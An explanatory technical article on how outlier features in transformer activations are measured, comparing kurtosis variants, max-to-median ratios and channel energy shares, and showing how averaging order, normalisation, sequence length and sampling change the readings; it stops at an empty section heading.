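# Measuring outlier features with kurtosis and max-to-median activation ratios

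## What are outlier features, and why do studies need a number for them?

An outlier feature is a coordinate of a neural network's internal activations whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates in the same layer. Outlier features develop during training, and researchers have found them in most of the transformers (the architecture behind current language models) they have examined. These features make a model hard to run in low-precision arithmetic. They also cause problems for interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal values represent, because a few huge coordinates can dominate the standard measurements. Many changes to architecture and training aim to remove outlier features, and to judge whether such a change has worked, researchers need a measure of how severe the outliers were before and after.

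### The activation matrix and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers. Stacking the vectors for $n$ tokens gives the $n \times d$ activation matrix $\mathbf{X}$. Each row is one token's vector, and each column, called a channel, holds the values of one coordinate across all the tokens. Some papers call a channel a neuron, a dimension or a feature, hence the term "outlier features". The width $d$ is 768 in small models and several thousand in larger ones.

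A transformer layer does not replace these vectors. It reads them, computes something and adds the result back, so each token has a running vector that passes through the whole network, called the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update as

$$\mathbf{H}_{i+1} = \mathbf{H}_i + \mathcal{F}_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{H}_i)),$$

where $\mathbf{H}_i$ is the activation matrix entering block $i$, and $\mathcal{F}_i$ is either an attention block, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Since blocks only add, a huge value from one block stays in the stream until a later block adds its opposite. In Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the huge values enter at block 4 of 64 and a matching negative contribution cancels them at block 62.

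The normalisation step, RMSNorm, rescales each token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ to a fixed length by computing $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\,\mathbf{h}/\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$, usually followed by a learned scale for each channel. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean.) Because the length is fixed, one giant channel shrinks all the others. For example, if all 4,096 channels of a vector equal 0.2, RMSNorm turns each of them into 1. If one channel is raised to 2,622, it becomes about 64 and the rest become about 0.005.

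The figure of 2,622 is a real one. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, listed the largest magnitudes in one activation matrix of LLaMA2-7B, out of roughly 40,000 values:

| 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | 100th | Top 1% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 45.7 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The four largest values are in just two channels, 1415 and 2533, and occur on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

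### Three patterns under one name

Papers use the word "outlier" for at least three different patterns in the activation matrix. The numbers below are invented but similar in size to those in published examples.

| Token | Ordinary channel | Large on most tokens | Massive activation | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | −60 | 2,000 | 179 |
| Second | −0.2 | −45 | 0.4 | 181 |
| Third | 0.1 | −20 | −0.3 | 180 |
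| Fourth | −0.4 | −67 | 0.2 | 180 |

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) made channels that are large on most tokens widely known. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, it found about 150,000 outlying values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in 6 channels. Setting those channels to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

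A massive activation is an extreme value that appears in a few channels at a few token positions. In LLaMA2-7B, these values barely change with the input. The largest averaged 2,557 across 100 text sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. Perplexity went to infinity when Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero, but stayed at 5.47 when they substituted the average values, so the model was using them as constants. Not all models depend on them this way. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models, and in Falcon-2-11B zeroing the values only raised perplexity from 4.91 to 5.28.

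Outlier features and massive activations occur in separate channels in some models but overlap in others. Sun and colleagues found 10 channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that met the *LLM.int8()* definition of an outlier feature, and none of them was a channel with massive activations. In GPT2-Medium, however, the same channels are large at every position and most extreme at the first token, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found a channel in Qwen3-235B-A22B that exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens.

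The better evidence for treating massive activations and persistently large channels as separate comes from models in which a change to the attention mechanism removed only the massive activations. Qwen3-Next has a learned gate in its attention blocks, and its residual stream peaks at only 38.5, with no prominent massive activations. Yet channel 1572 is still consistently larger than the rest across tokens. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has a learned substitute for the attention that other models direct at the first token. It also lacks massive activations but still has persistently large channels.

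The constant offset has received less attention. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) describe channels whose mean is large relative to their variation from token to token, and find them prominent in the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold3. Offsets affect measurements differently from massive activations. A perfectly constant channel adds nothing to the variance of the activations, however large its value. Subtracting the mean activation vector removes this offset but leaves a spike on one token in a thousand almost unchanged.

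Real channels can mix the two. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found a channel with a mean of 180.0 in the final layer of XLNet, an older language model, while the other channels averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The large mean looks like an offset, but the paper also reports that such channels vary much more than ordinary ones.

### What one large value does to 8-bit arithmetic

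Quantisation means storing numbers in few bits, which saves memory and can speed up computation. An 8-bit integer has only about 255 levels, so the usual method scales a group of numbers to make the largest absolute value 127, then rounds each one to a whole number. The largest absolute value therefore sets the spacing between levels for the whole group.

Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, gives a small example with nine values from one token's vector. The table lists them by size, along with what each becomes after a round trip through 8 bits, first without and then with a tenth value, −67, from an outlier channel:

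| Original | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.29 | 0.34 | −0.38 | −0.53 | −2.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the outlier | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.33 | −0.38 | −0.53 | −2.11 |
| With the outlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 | −2.11 |

Without the outlier, the largest magnitude is 2.11, so neighbouring levels are about 0.017 apart (2.11/127) and no value is off by more than about 0.01. The outlier increases the spacing to about 0.53 (67/127).

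Three values have vanished, and four that used to be distinct are now identical. The outlier itself comes through perfectly.

The LLaMA2-7B figures are far worse. With one scale for the whole matrix, the levels would be 2,622/127, or about 21, apart, and anything below about 10.3 would round to zero. The 100th largest value is 10.6, so only about a hundred of the roughly 40,000 numbers would not round to zero.

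Giving each token its own scale limits the damage from a massive activation to the few tokens that have one. It helps little when a channel is large on most tokens, because nearly every row then contains an outlier. Outliers can severely reduce a quantised model's accuracy. In *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), plain 8-bit quantisation reduced a BERT model's accuracy on a two-way classification task from 89.66% to 54.33%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

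### Why interpretability researchers care

For interpretability, the first puzzle is why outliers line up with single channels. Blocks read from and write to the residual stream through weight matrices, so one could rotate the stream, rotate those matrices to match, and have a network that computes the same thing in different coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that if nothing favours particular axes, a large component should spread over all $d$ of them, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each. Since the outliers are instead concentrated in single channels, something in training evidently favours the axes.

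A more practical worry is that a single large channel can dominate measures of similarity between tokens. Researchers often compare two tokens by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel split cosine similarity into a contribution from each channel and found that one channel out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the expected similarity in two layers of XLNet. When they deleted a single channel from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new similarity scores accounted for under 5% of the variance in the old ones, so the deletion almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar. The channels that dominated the scores were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions, so it is hard to defend the scores as a summary of what a model uses.

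Variance has the same problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in ten language models, 70 to 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers lay along one direction, which they trace to massive activations. Any method scored by the share of variance it reconstructs can then do very well by getting that direction right. The main case is sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Those trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

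### Why a fixed cutoff fails

The obvious way to measure outliers is to count the channels whose activations reach a chosen threshold. Dettmers and colleagues chose a magnitude of 6 because using 16-bit precision for every channel that reached it, and quantising the rest, nearly eliminated the loss of performance. They also required an outlier to affect at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions, limits they set so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier. The rule was fitted to a particular group of models and one quantisation method. In a different model, with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer passed 6 at some point, and they looked for a measure without an arbitrary threshold.

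A fixed threshold of 6 is a problem because the overall scale of the residual stream is almost meaningless. Multiplying the token embeddings and the output of every block by ten doesn't change the model's predictions, because each normalisation step, including the one before the final prediction, divides the factor out. The relative rounding error in the 8-bit recipe above also stays the same, because its scale adjusts to the largest value. But every channel that used to reach 0.6 now reaches 6 and counts as an outlier.

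Trained models differ in scale by more than that. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) report in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* that the largest early-layer magnitude is about 300 in LLaMA3.1-8B and about 9,057 in Qwen2.5-7B, two models of similar size.

Sun and colleagues partly dealt with this by requiring a massive activation to exceed 100 and be around 1,000 times the median. That works for the large models they had in mind. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) applied this definition to Pythia, a family of models of different sizes with public training checkpoints. They found that the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, fails both tests. Its largest value is well under 100 and only 83 times the median, although it stands out from the other values just as sharply as in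 the bigger models. The ratio is 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion one. Under a yes-or-no rule, the small model has no massive activations, but the ratio shows that it has a weaker version of the same thing.

Absolute activation size matters in float16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers above roughly 65,500. Owen and colleagues note that activations in Gemma-3 exceed this limit and turn into infinities. For most other purposes, the relative size of channels matters instead. For this reason, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* that a measure of outliers should not depend on activation scale. They use two measures that meet this requirement. Kurtosis reflects how unevenly magnitude is spread over the channels, and the max-to-median ratio compares a token's largest channel with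 its median one.

Kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio do not depend on the scale of the activations, but a fall in either after a change to the architecture, optimiser or training recipe does not by itself establish what changed in the model. Each statistic combines persistent channels, massive activations and offsets into one number, and GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next show that one of these can disappear while another remains. The number also depends on the choice of axes. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the residual stream of a trained model, its kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, the value for Gaussian noise, even though a rotation can be undone and so destroys no information.

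## How are kurtosis, max-to-median ratios and channel magnitudes calculated?

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a set of numbers divided by the square of their average second power. A few large values are enough to raise this ratio, because a value of 20 adds 400 times as much as a value of 1 to the average second power, but 160,000 times as much to the average fourth power.

Papers on outlier features all use this recipe but apply it to different numbers. Some compute one magnitude per channel and apply it across channels. Others apply it to the channel values of a single token, or to all the values in a matrix. A model with no outliers has a kurtosis of 1, 3 or 0 depending on the choice, so readers usually can't compare kurtosis values from different papers directly.

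### Kurtosis of channel sizes

He and colleagues first give each channel a size, the root mean square (RMS) of its values over $n$ tokens:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n} X_{\alpha,j}^2}$$

They then take the kurtosis of the $d$ sizes, without subtracting a mean:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{X}) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} s_j^2\right)^2}$$

This channel-RMS kurtosis is 1 when all channels have the same size, and approaches $d$ when one channel dwarfs the rest.

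Kurtosis is easier to interpret when written as $\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{X}) = d\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is channel $j$'s share of the total squared size, often called its share of the energy. Economists use the same sum of squared shares, called the Herfindahl index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Dividing $d$ by the kurtosis gives the number of equally large channels that would produce the same kurtosis if all other channels were zero. At a width of 768, a kurtosis of 91 corresponds to about 8 channels, and a kurtosis of 660 to little more than one.

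### Kurtosis within one token

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether the axes of the residual stream were special. They treated the channel values of a single token as a sample, took the kurtosis of that sample, and averaged the result over many tokens. *From Attention to Activation* writes out the formula for a token with channel values $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and mean $\mu$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

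Here, the kurtosis without outliers is 3. Suppose the axes are arbitrary, so that each feature the model represents points in a random direction. One can draw a random direction in $d$ dimensions by sampling $d$ independent Gaussian values and rescaling them, so each feature contributes roughly Gaussian values to the channels. Sums of these values are also roughly Gaussian, and a Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. An average well above 3 is therefore evidence that the axes are special. However, an average of 3 doesn't prove that they are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that features with Gaussian activations would produce it too.

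The smallest possible kurtosis is 1, which occurs when half the channels equal some number and the other half equal its negative. The largest is $d - 2 + 1/(d-1)$, or about 766 for a width of $d = 768$, and occurs when all channels but one are equal.

The channel-RMS kurtosis of the same Gaussian data would be about 1, because averaging over tokens evens out the channels. With $n$ independent tokens, each $s_j^2$ is an average of $n$ squared Gaussian values and has a relative variance of $2/n$. The expected kurtosis is therefore close to $1 + 2/n$, which is 3 for one token and 1.002 for a thousand. Tokens in real text resemble each other, so the kurtosis falls more slowly as $n$ grows. If all $n$ vectors were identical, it would stay at 3.

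Subtracting $\mu$ usually makes little difference. He et al. repeated one set of experiments with the mean subtracted and saw no qualitative change in how kurtosis developed. But $\mu$ is an average over a token's channels, so subtracting it leaves each channel's own offset in place. If one channel is fixed at 180 on every token and the other 767 are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the per-token kurtosis is about 730, close to the maximum, even though the giant channel carries no information about the input. Detecting offsets requires a different statistic, such as the mean-to-spread ratio, which compares the average activation vector with how much the channels vary from token to token.

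### The maximum grows with width

Both versions have a maximum near the width $d$, so wider models can reach higher scores. *From Attention to Activation* treats a token as Gaussian noise plus one channel of size $\alpha$, and shows that kurtosis is roughly $d - 4$ when $\alpha = d$. The paper concludes that larger models should have larger kurtosis.

That conclusion depends on how fast the outlier grows. If a single channel stays 20 times as large as the others, channel-RMS kurtosis falls from 91 at a width of 768 to 33 at a width of 4,096. It falls because the ordinary channels become numerous enough to hold most of the energy. If the channel is 100 times as large as the others, kurtosis rises from 660 to about 2,060 over the same widths.

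The paper's own GPT-2-style models show how much the ceiling matters. For the first token, the average kurtosis over layers was:

| Parameters | Width | First-token kurtosis | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 512 | 313.8 | 62% |
| 130M | 768 | 514.9 | 67% |
| 350M | 1,024 | 820.3 | 80% |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 1,656.5 | 81% |

Kurtosis increases more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but most of that comes from the fourfold increase in width. As a share of the maximum possible at each model's width, kurtosis increases by less than a third.

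### Excess kurtosis and pooled values

Many statistics packages subtract 3 from the kurtosis so that a Gaussian distribution scores 0. The result is called excess kurtosis, but papers sometimes omit the word "excess". A value of 2 means heavier tails than a Gaussian if it is excess kurtosis, but lighter tails if it is ordinary kurtosis, where a Gaussian scores 3 and a uniform distribution scores 1.8.

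Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, use excess kurtosis to study training in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format in which small blocks of values share a scale. They calculate it for whole tensors (the full arrays of activations or weights in a layer) and for blocks of 16 by 16 values, because a value can badly reduce the precision of its neighbours without being unusual for the tensor as a whole. The paper compared Qwen models, which use standard attention, with a model that uses gated linear attention, an alternative that takes less compute. The linear-attention model had lighter tails across whole tensors, but some of its blocks still had high kurtosis. A block's excess kurtosis cannot exceed about 251 because it has only 256 values, while a tensor with millions of values has practically no limit.

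Pooling tokens also mixes up large channels with large tokens. Suppose each token's channel values follow a Gaussian distribution, but one token in a hundred has values ten times as large as the rest. Each token on its own has a kurtosis of 3, but the pooled values have a kurtosis of about 77, even though no channel tends to be larger than any other.

Kaliaperumal defines kurtosis only as the fourth standardised moment, which could describe either the per-token or the pooled calculation.

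### Kurtosis of one channel over tokens

One can also fix a channel and take the kurtosis of its values over $n$ tokens. If $\mu_j$ is the channel's mean, then

$$\kappa_j = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_\alpha (X_{\alpha,j}-\mu_j)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_\alpha (X_{\alpha,j}-\mu_j)^2\right)^2}.$$

This has the same formula as the per-token version and the same Gaussian baseline of 3, but it answers a different question. A channel that varies in a Gaussian way scores 3 even if it is 20 times larger than all the others, because the calculation never compares it with them. A constant offset with Gaussian noise around it also scores 3. A channel that equals 1,000 on one token in a thousand and is ordinary elsewhere scores about 1,000.

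High values along this axis therefore indicate rare spikes, including massive activations, but don't show whether any channels are persistently large. They aren't necessarily a problem, since a channel of modest size would have high kurtosis just because it responds only to an uncommon word.

### The max-to-median ratio

The max-to-median ratio (MMR) is closer to the rounding problem that made outliers a concern in the first place. For each token, He and colleagues divide the largest absolute channel value by the median absolute value, then aggregate over tokens:

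$$\mathrm{MMR}(\mathbf{X}) = \mathrm{Aggregate}_\alpha\left(\frac{\max_j |X_{\alpha,j}|}{\mathrm{median}_j |X_{\alpha,j}|}\right)$$

The max-to-median ratio equals 1 when all values have the same magnitude and has no upper limit. The ratios are usually averaged, but one comparison used the maximum over the batch.

If each token has its own 8-bit scale, at least half of its channels round to zero once its max-to-median ratio passes 254, because the median is then less than half the gap between levels. In a 4-bit format with seven levels on each side of zero, the threshold is 14.

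A healthy model's max-to-median ratio can be well above the minimum of 1, because the largest of many Gaussian values is typically several times the median in absolute value. The median absolute value of a standard Gaussian is 0.674, and the largest absolute value among 768 draws averages about 3.4, which gives a ratio of about 5.0. The ratio rises slowly with width, to about 5.7 at 4,096 channels and 6 at 12,288. Somewhat heavier tails raise it further. Values from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and a kurtosis of 6, give a ratio of about 10 at a width of 768, even when every channel follows the same distribution.

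*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) expands MMR as "max-to-mean ratio" in the abstract but as "max-to-median ratio" in the body, where it attributes the measure to He and colleagues. The two ratios are close when there is one moderate outlier. For one channel of size 20 and 767 of size 1, the max-to-mean ratio is 19.5 and the max-to-median ratio is 20. They diverge when outliers are larger or more numerous, because outliers raise the mean but not the median. If 76 of the 768 channels have size 20, the max-to-mean ratio falls to 6.9 while the max-to-median ratio stays at 20. If a single channel has size 2,000, the ratios are 555 and 2,000. The max-to-mean ratio also cannot exceed the number of channels.

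The table collects the baselines so far. "No outliers" here means independent Gaussian values with the same spread in every channel.

| Statistic | Numbers it compares | No outliers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-RMS kurtosis | $d$ channel sizes | 1 | $d$ |
| Per-token kurtosis | $d$ channels of one token | 3 | about $d-2$ |
| Excess kurtosis | $N$ values, from a token, block or tensor | 0 | about $N-5$ |
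| Kurtosis of one channel | its values on $n$ tokens | 3 | about $n-2$ |
| MMR | $d$ channels of one token | about 5 at $d=768$ | none |

### Magnitudes of individual channels

A study can also report the magnitudes of individual channels, usually as their RMS or largest absolute value. This identifies which channels are large, which a single kurtosis or ratio cannot do. Dong and colleagues, for example, track the few largest magnitudes in a layer and check whether they stay in the same channels. Because these magnitudes depend on the overall scale of the activations, they should be reported with the magnitude of an ordinary channel from the same layer for comparison.

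Counting the channels above a cutoff has the same weakness, and the count also depends on how often a channel has to pass the cutoff. Elhage and colleagues counted 20 to 60 channels per layer that exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This test is easy to pass with 131,072 tokens, because a Gaussian channel with a standard deviation of only 1.34 would be expected to reach 6 about once. The rule that Dettmers and colleagues used requires large values at 6% of positions, which a Gaussian channel would need a standard deviation of about 3.2 to meet. When Sun and colleagues applied that rule to the LLaMA2 models, they also required a channel to qualify on more than 90 of 100 sequences. The count of 20 to 60 and the 6 channels that Dettmers and colleagues reported therefore measure different things, in addition to coming from different models.

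A third option is the share of energy in the top 1% of channels, which does not depend on scale and is easy to explain. If all channels had the same magnitude, the top 1% would hold 1% of the energy. For one token with Gaussian values, the share is about 8% because some values are larger by chance. *From Attention to Activation* uses a similar measure, the share of a token's energy in its largest channel.

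Kaliaperumal measured both kurtosis and the top-1% share in BERT-base:

| Layer | Kurtosis | Energy in top 1% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 9 | 15% |
| 1 | 14 | 21% |
| 2 | 41 | 29% |
| 4 | 73 | 37% |
| 10 | 135 | 49% |
| 11 | 271 | 55% |
| Pooler | 73 | 53% |

Kurtosis and the top channels' share of the energy rise together up to layer 11. At the pooler, the last stage of the model, kurtosis drops by nearly three quarters while the energy share barely moves. Layer 4 and the pooler have the same kurtosis, yet the top channels hold 37% of the energy at layer 4 and 53% at the pooler. Kurtosis depends heavily on how the energy is divided among the top few channels, but the energy share does not depend on that division. The figures come from only 64 validation examples, which Kaliaperumal lists as a limitation, so small differences between layers mean little.

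### More outliers can mean lower kurtosis

The difference is easiest to see in an example with exact numbers. Take a layer with 768 channels whose values have a magnitude of 1 on every token, and replace $k$ of them with channels of magnitude $a$. The channel-RMS kurtosis is then

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{768\,(k a^4 + 768 - k)}{(k a^2 + 768 - k)^2}.$$

| Large channels | Magnitude | Channel-RMS kurtosis | MMR | Energy in top 8 channels |
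|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 20 | 91 | 20 | 35% |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 51% |
| 20 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 37% |
| 76 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | 1.9 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 660 | 100 | 93% |

Adding a second large channel raises kurtosis slightly, and each one after that lowers it. With 76 large channels, a tenth of the layer, kurtosis is about a ninth of its value with one, even though the large channels' share of the energy has risen from 34% to 98%. Kurtosis falls because the energy is spread across many equal channels instead of being dominated by one. Once the large channels hold nearly all the energy, kurtosis is close to $768/k$, where $k$ is the number of large channels.

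If a change to training turned one outlier channel into 76, kurtosis would fall, so the change would look like a success in a paper that reported only kurtosis. The top-1% energy share would fall too, because 76 channels are far more than 1% of the layer. MMR would stay at 20, which is correct for assessing rounding because the largest value is still 20 times the typical one, but it would not reflect the change in the number of outliers. A count of channels above 5 would show the increase.

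MMR can also miss large channels, as the row with 400 of them shows. More than half the channels in that row are large, so the median is 20 and the ratio falls to 1. It is hard to say whether the 400 channels are still outliers at that point or whether the other 368 are unusually small.

He et al. found that kurtosis and MMR were highly correlated in their experiments, and in practice the two often rise and fall together. Their result describes the models they trained, though, and an intervention that spreads outliers over more channels could break the correlation.

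### The order of averaging

Averaging over tokens before comparing channels can give a very different result from comparing channels first. Suppose each token has a value of 20 in one randomly chosen channel and values of magnitude 1 in the other 767. Each token then has an MMR of 20 and a kurtosis of about 91. Over many tokens, however, all the channels have the same RMS, about 1.23, so the channel-RMS kurtosis is 1, and it would be higher only if the large values kept landing in the same channel.

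Rare spikes produce the opposite disagreement. Suppose all values have magnitude 1, except that one channel reaches 1,000 on one token in a thousand. The squared spike is a million, so the channel's RMS over a thousand tokens is 31.6 even though 999 of its values are ordinary. Different summaries of the same activations then give:

| Summary | Reading |
|---|---|
| Channel-RMS kurtosis | 246 |
| Maximum MMR over tokens | 1,000 |
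| Mean MMR over tokens | 2 |
| Median MMR over tokens | 1 |

Real models have spikes like this. In the activation matrices that Sun and colleagues published, the largest value is about 13,000 times the matrix's median for LLaMA2-7B, 3,200 times for LLaMA2-13B and 24,000 times for Mixtral-8x7B. If one token in a sequence of 4,096 had an MMR of 13,000, it would add only about 3 to the mean MMR across the sequence and would not noticeably affect the median MMR.

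Sequence length matters for the same reason, because massive activations often appear on the first token and each sequence has only one first token. If the first token of every sequence in the 768-channel example has a spike of 1,000, the channel-RMS kurtosis is about 637 for 128-token sequences, 396 for 512 tokens and 46 for 4,096, even though the model is the same. He et al. trained with all three lengths on different datasets, so their comparisons within one dataset are safer than comparisons between datasets.

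*From Attention to Activation* avoids much of this by reporting the first token separately. In its standard 1.4-billion-parameter model, average kurtosis was 1,656.5 for the first token and 351.9 for the others. The abstract gives only the first-token figure. The average over all positions in a 256-token sequence, the training length, would be about 357.

Separating the positions also reveals changes that a single average would hide. In the paper, a 60-million-parameter model was trained with softmax-1, a modified attention formula that lets an attention head ignore every token. Kurtosis fell from 313.8 to 105.6 for the first token but rose from 77.9 to 81.4 for the other tokens. The average over 256 positions would have risen from about 79 to 81, suggesting that softmax-1 had little effect.

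The last step is usually to average over layers, which raises similar problems. The seven readings in Kaliaperumal's table average 88, but only two of the listed layers, both at 73, are close to that value.

### Sampling error

The standard error of kurtosis estimated from $N$ independent Gaussian values is about $\sqrt{24/N}$. One token with 768 channels therefore gives $3 \pm 0.18$, and an average over a thousand independent tokens has a standard error below 0.01. The MMR of a single Gaussian token varies by about 0.5 around its average of 5. Errors of this size hardly matter when the values of interest are in the hundreds.

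Kurtosis estimates get much worse when the outliers are rare, because the error in an average fourth power depends on the average eighth power, which a few extreme values can dominate. In the example above, where one token in a thousand has a spike of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no spike, which gives a channel-RMS kurtosis of 1. It has a 37% chance of containing one spike, which gives 246, and an 18% chance of containing two, which gives 401. A sample of 10,000 tokens would typically contain between 7 and 13 spikes and give a kurtosis between about 175 and 304.

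Sampling whole sequences from the start keeps the first token's frequency constant, which removes part of this noise. The measurement still depends on the text, because particular words and punctuation marks can also cause spikes. In Mixtral-8x7B, for example, Sun and colleagues found massive activations on delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of".

Another problem is that maximum-based statistics tend to rise as the sample grows. A count of channels that pass a cutoff "at least once" can never fall as tokens are added, so two such counts are comparable only if they use the same number of tokens. Sample sizes in this literature vary widely. Kaliaperumal used 64 examples of up to 128 tokens each, while Vlassis and colleagues used 8,196 samples of 1,024 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens.

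### Where to read the activations

Studies measure activations at different points in the transformer. *From Attention to Activation* measures the residual stream immediately after a block adds its output. For their smaller models, He and colleagues measure the residual stream as it enters the attention block, and report similar results before the feed-forward block. Vlassis and colleagues calculate kurtosis and MMR for each token. They use the output of the last transformer block when comparing the metrics with accuracy, and the input to the last linear layer when varying the learning rate. Their per-token kurtosis is therefore a different statistic from the channel-RMS kurtosis of He and colleagues, and it describes only the end of the network.

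Measuring before or after normalisation can affect the results more than the other choices in the calculation. But RMSNorm without learned parameters divides all of a token's channels by the same number, so it leaves that token's max-to-median ratio (MMR) and kurtosis unchanged. He and colleagues note that MMR has this property and conclude that the choice of where to measure is partly redundant.

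Normalisation can change channel-RMS kurtosis, however, because it changes how much each token counts. In the earlier example of a thousand tokens with a single spike of 1,000, the channel-RMS kurtosis is 246 before RMSNorm and 1.001 after it. RMSNorm shrinks the token with the spike to the same length as the others, which reduces the spike to about 28. It doesn't reduce the kurtosis caused by a persistently large channel in this way, because every token has the same large value and is scaled by the same amount.

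This affects one of the main comparisons in He and colleagues' paper. In their experiments on a dataset of books, they measured standard models after the normalisation layer, but measured models trained without normalisation layers directly on the residual stream. If massive activations were the main source of kurtosis, measuring after normalisation would make the standard models' outliers look less severe than they were. This would bias the comparison against the paper's conclusion that removing normalisation reduces outliers.

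The learned scales in most normalisation layers can cancel out an outlier, so kurtosis and MMR can differ before and after the layer. Suppose one channel is 20 times larger than the rest, and the layer has learned a factor of 0.05 for it and 1 for the others. Every channel then has the same size after normalisation, and both kurtosis and MMR are 1, although the outlier remains in the residual stream. These values are correct for quantising the inputs to the next weight matrix, but interpreting the residual stream requires measuring before the normalisation layer, where the MMR is 20.

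## How do the measurements change during training?

A newly initialised transformer has almost no outlier features. Its weights are random, so nothing makes any channel much larger than the others, and channel-RMS kurtosis starts close to its minimum of 1. Outliers grow during training, often quickly, and in some layers they later shrink. A reported value therefore depends on when it was measured, and the ranking of two models can change between the middle of training and the end.

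### Kurtosis often peaks early

He and colleagues published the first systematic account of how kurtosis develops. They trained 130-million-parameter models with several kinds of normalisation layer on computer code, and kurtosis rose steeply in all of them. They reported a peak more than four orders of magnitude above the starting value. This can't be the ratio of two kurtosis values, because their formula only gives values from 1 to 768 in a model of this width. It would make sense as growth in kurtosis minus 1, which is tiny at the start (about 0.002 for a thousand independent Gaussian tokens).

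Layers of the same model can follow very different curves. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters and 24 blocks, kurtosis in layer 2 peaked above 1,000, which at a width of 2,048 corresponds to about two equally large channels. The final layers rarely had the most extreme values.

Large models can develop outliers early in training. A standard model with 7 billion parameters averaged a kurtosis above 600 across its layers within 6 billion tokens, a very short run for a model of that size. The high kurtosis in the 130-million-parameter models makes it seem unlikely, at least by this measure, that systematic outliers appear abruptly at around 7 billion parameters, as Dettmers and colleagues had suggested.

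He and colleagues compared these standard models with their Outlier Protected (OP) block, a design without the usual normalisation layers. At 1.2 billion parameters, the OP model's kurtosis rose slowly for most of training, to at most about 20. The standard model's kurtosis was much higher, especially early in training. When they extended the comparison to 90 billion tokens, the OP model's kurtosis stayed at least ten times lower throughout.

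In vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words, the standard model's average kurtosis peaked at around 20, compared with around 4.5 for the OP model. The standard model's kurtosis then fell sharply, and by the end of training it was lower than the OP model's. The OP block therefore appears to reduce outliers in vision transformers if we compare only peaks, but to increase them if we compare only final values.

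Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, report an apparently opposite trend. They compared three vision encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found larger outliers in the more extensively trained models. They attribute this to prolonged training with the AdamW optimiser. But these are separate models with different training recipes, and the comparison uses raw magnitudes inside feed-forward layers. The falling curve from He and colleagues is better evidence about what happens within one training run, although it comes from a single model size and 150 passes through one dataset.

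### A formula for the max-to-median ratio

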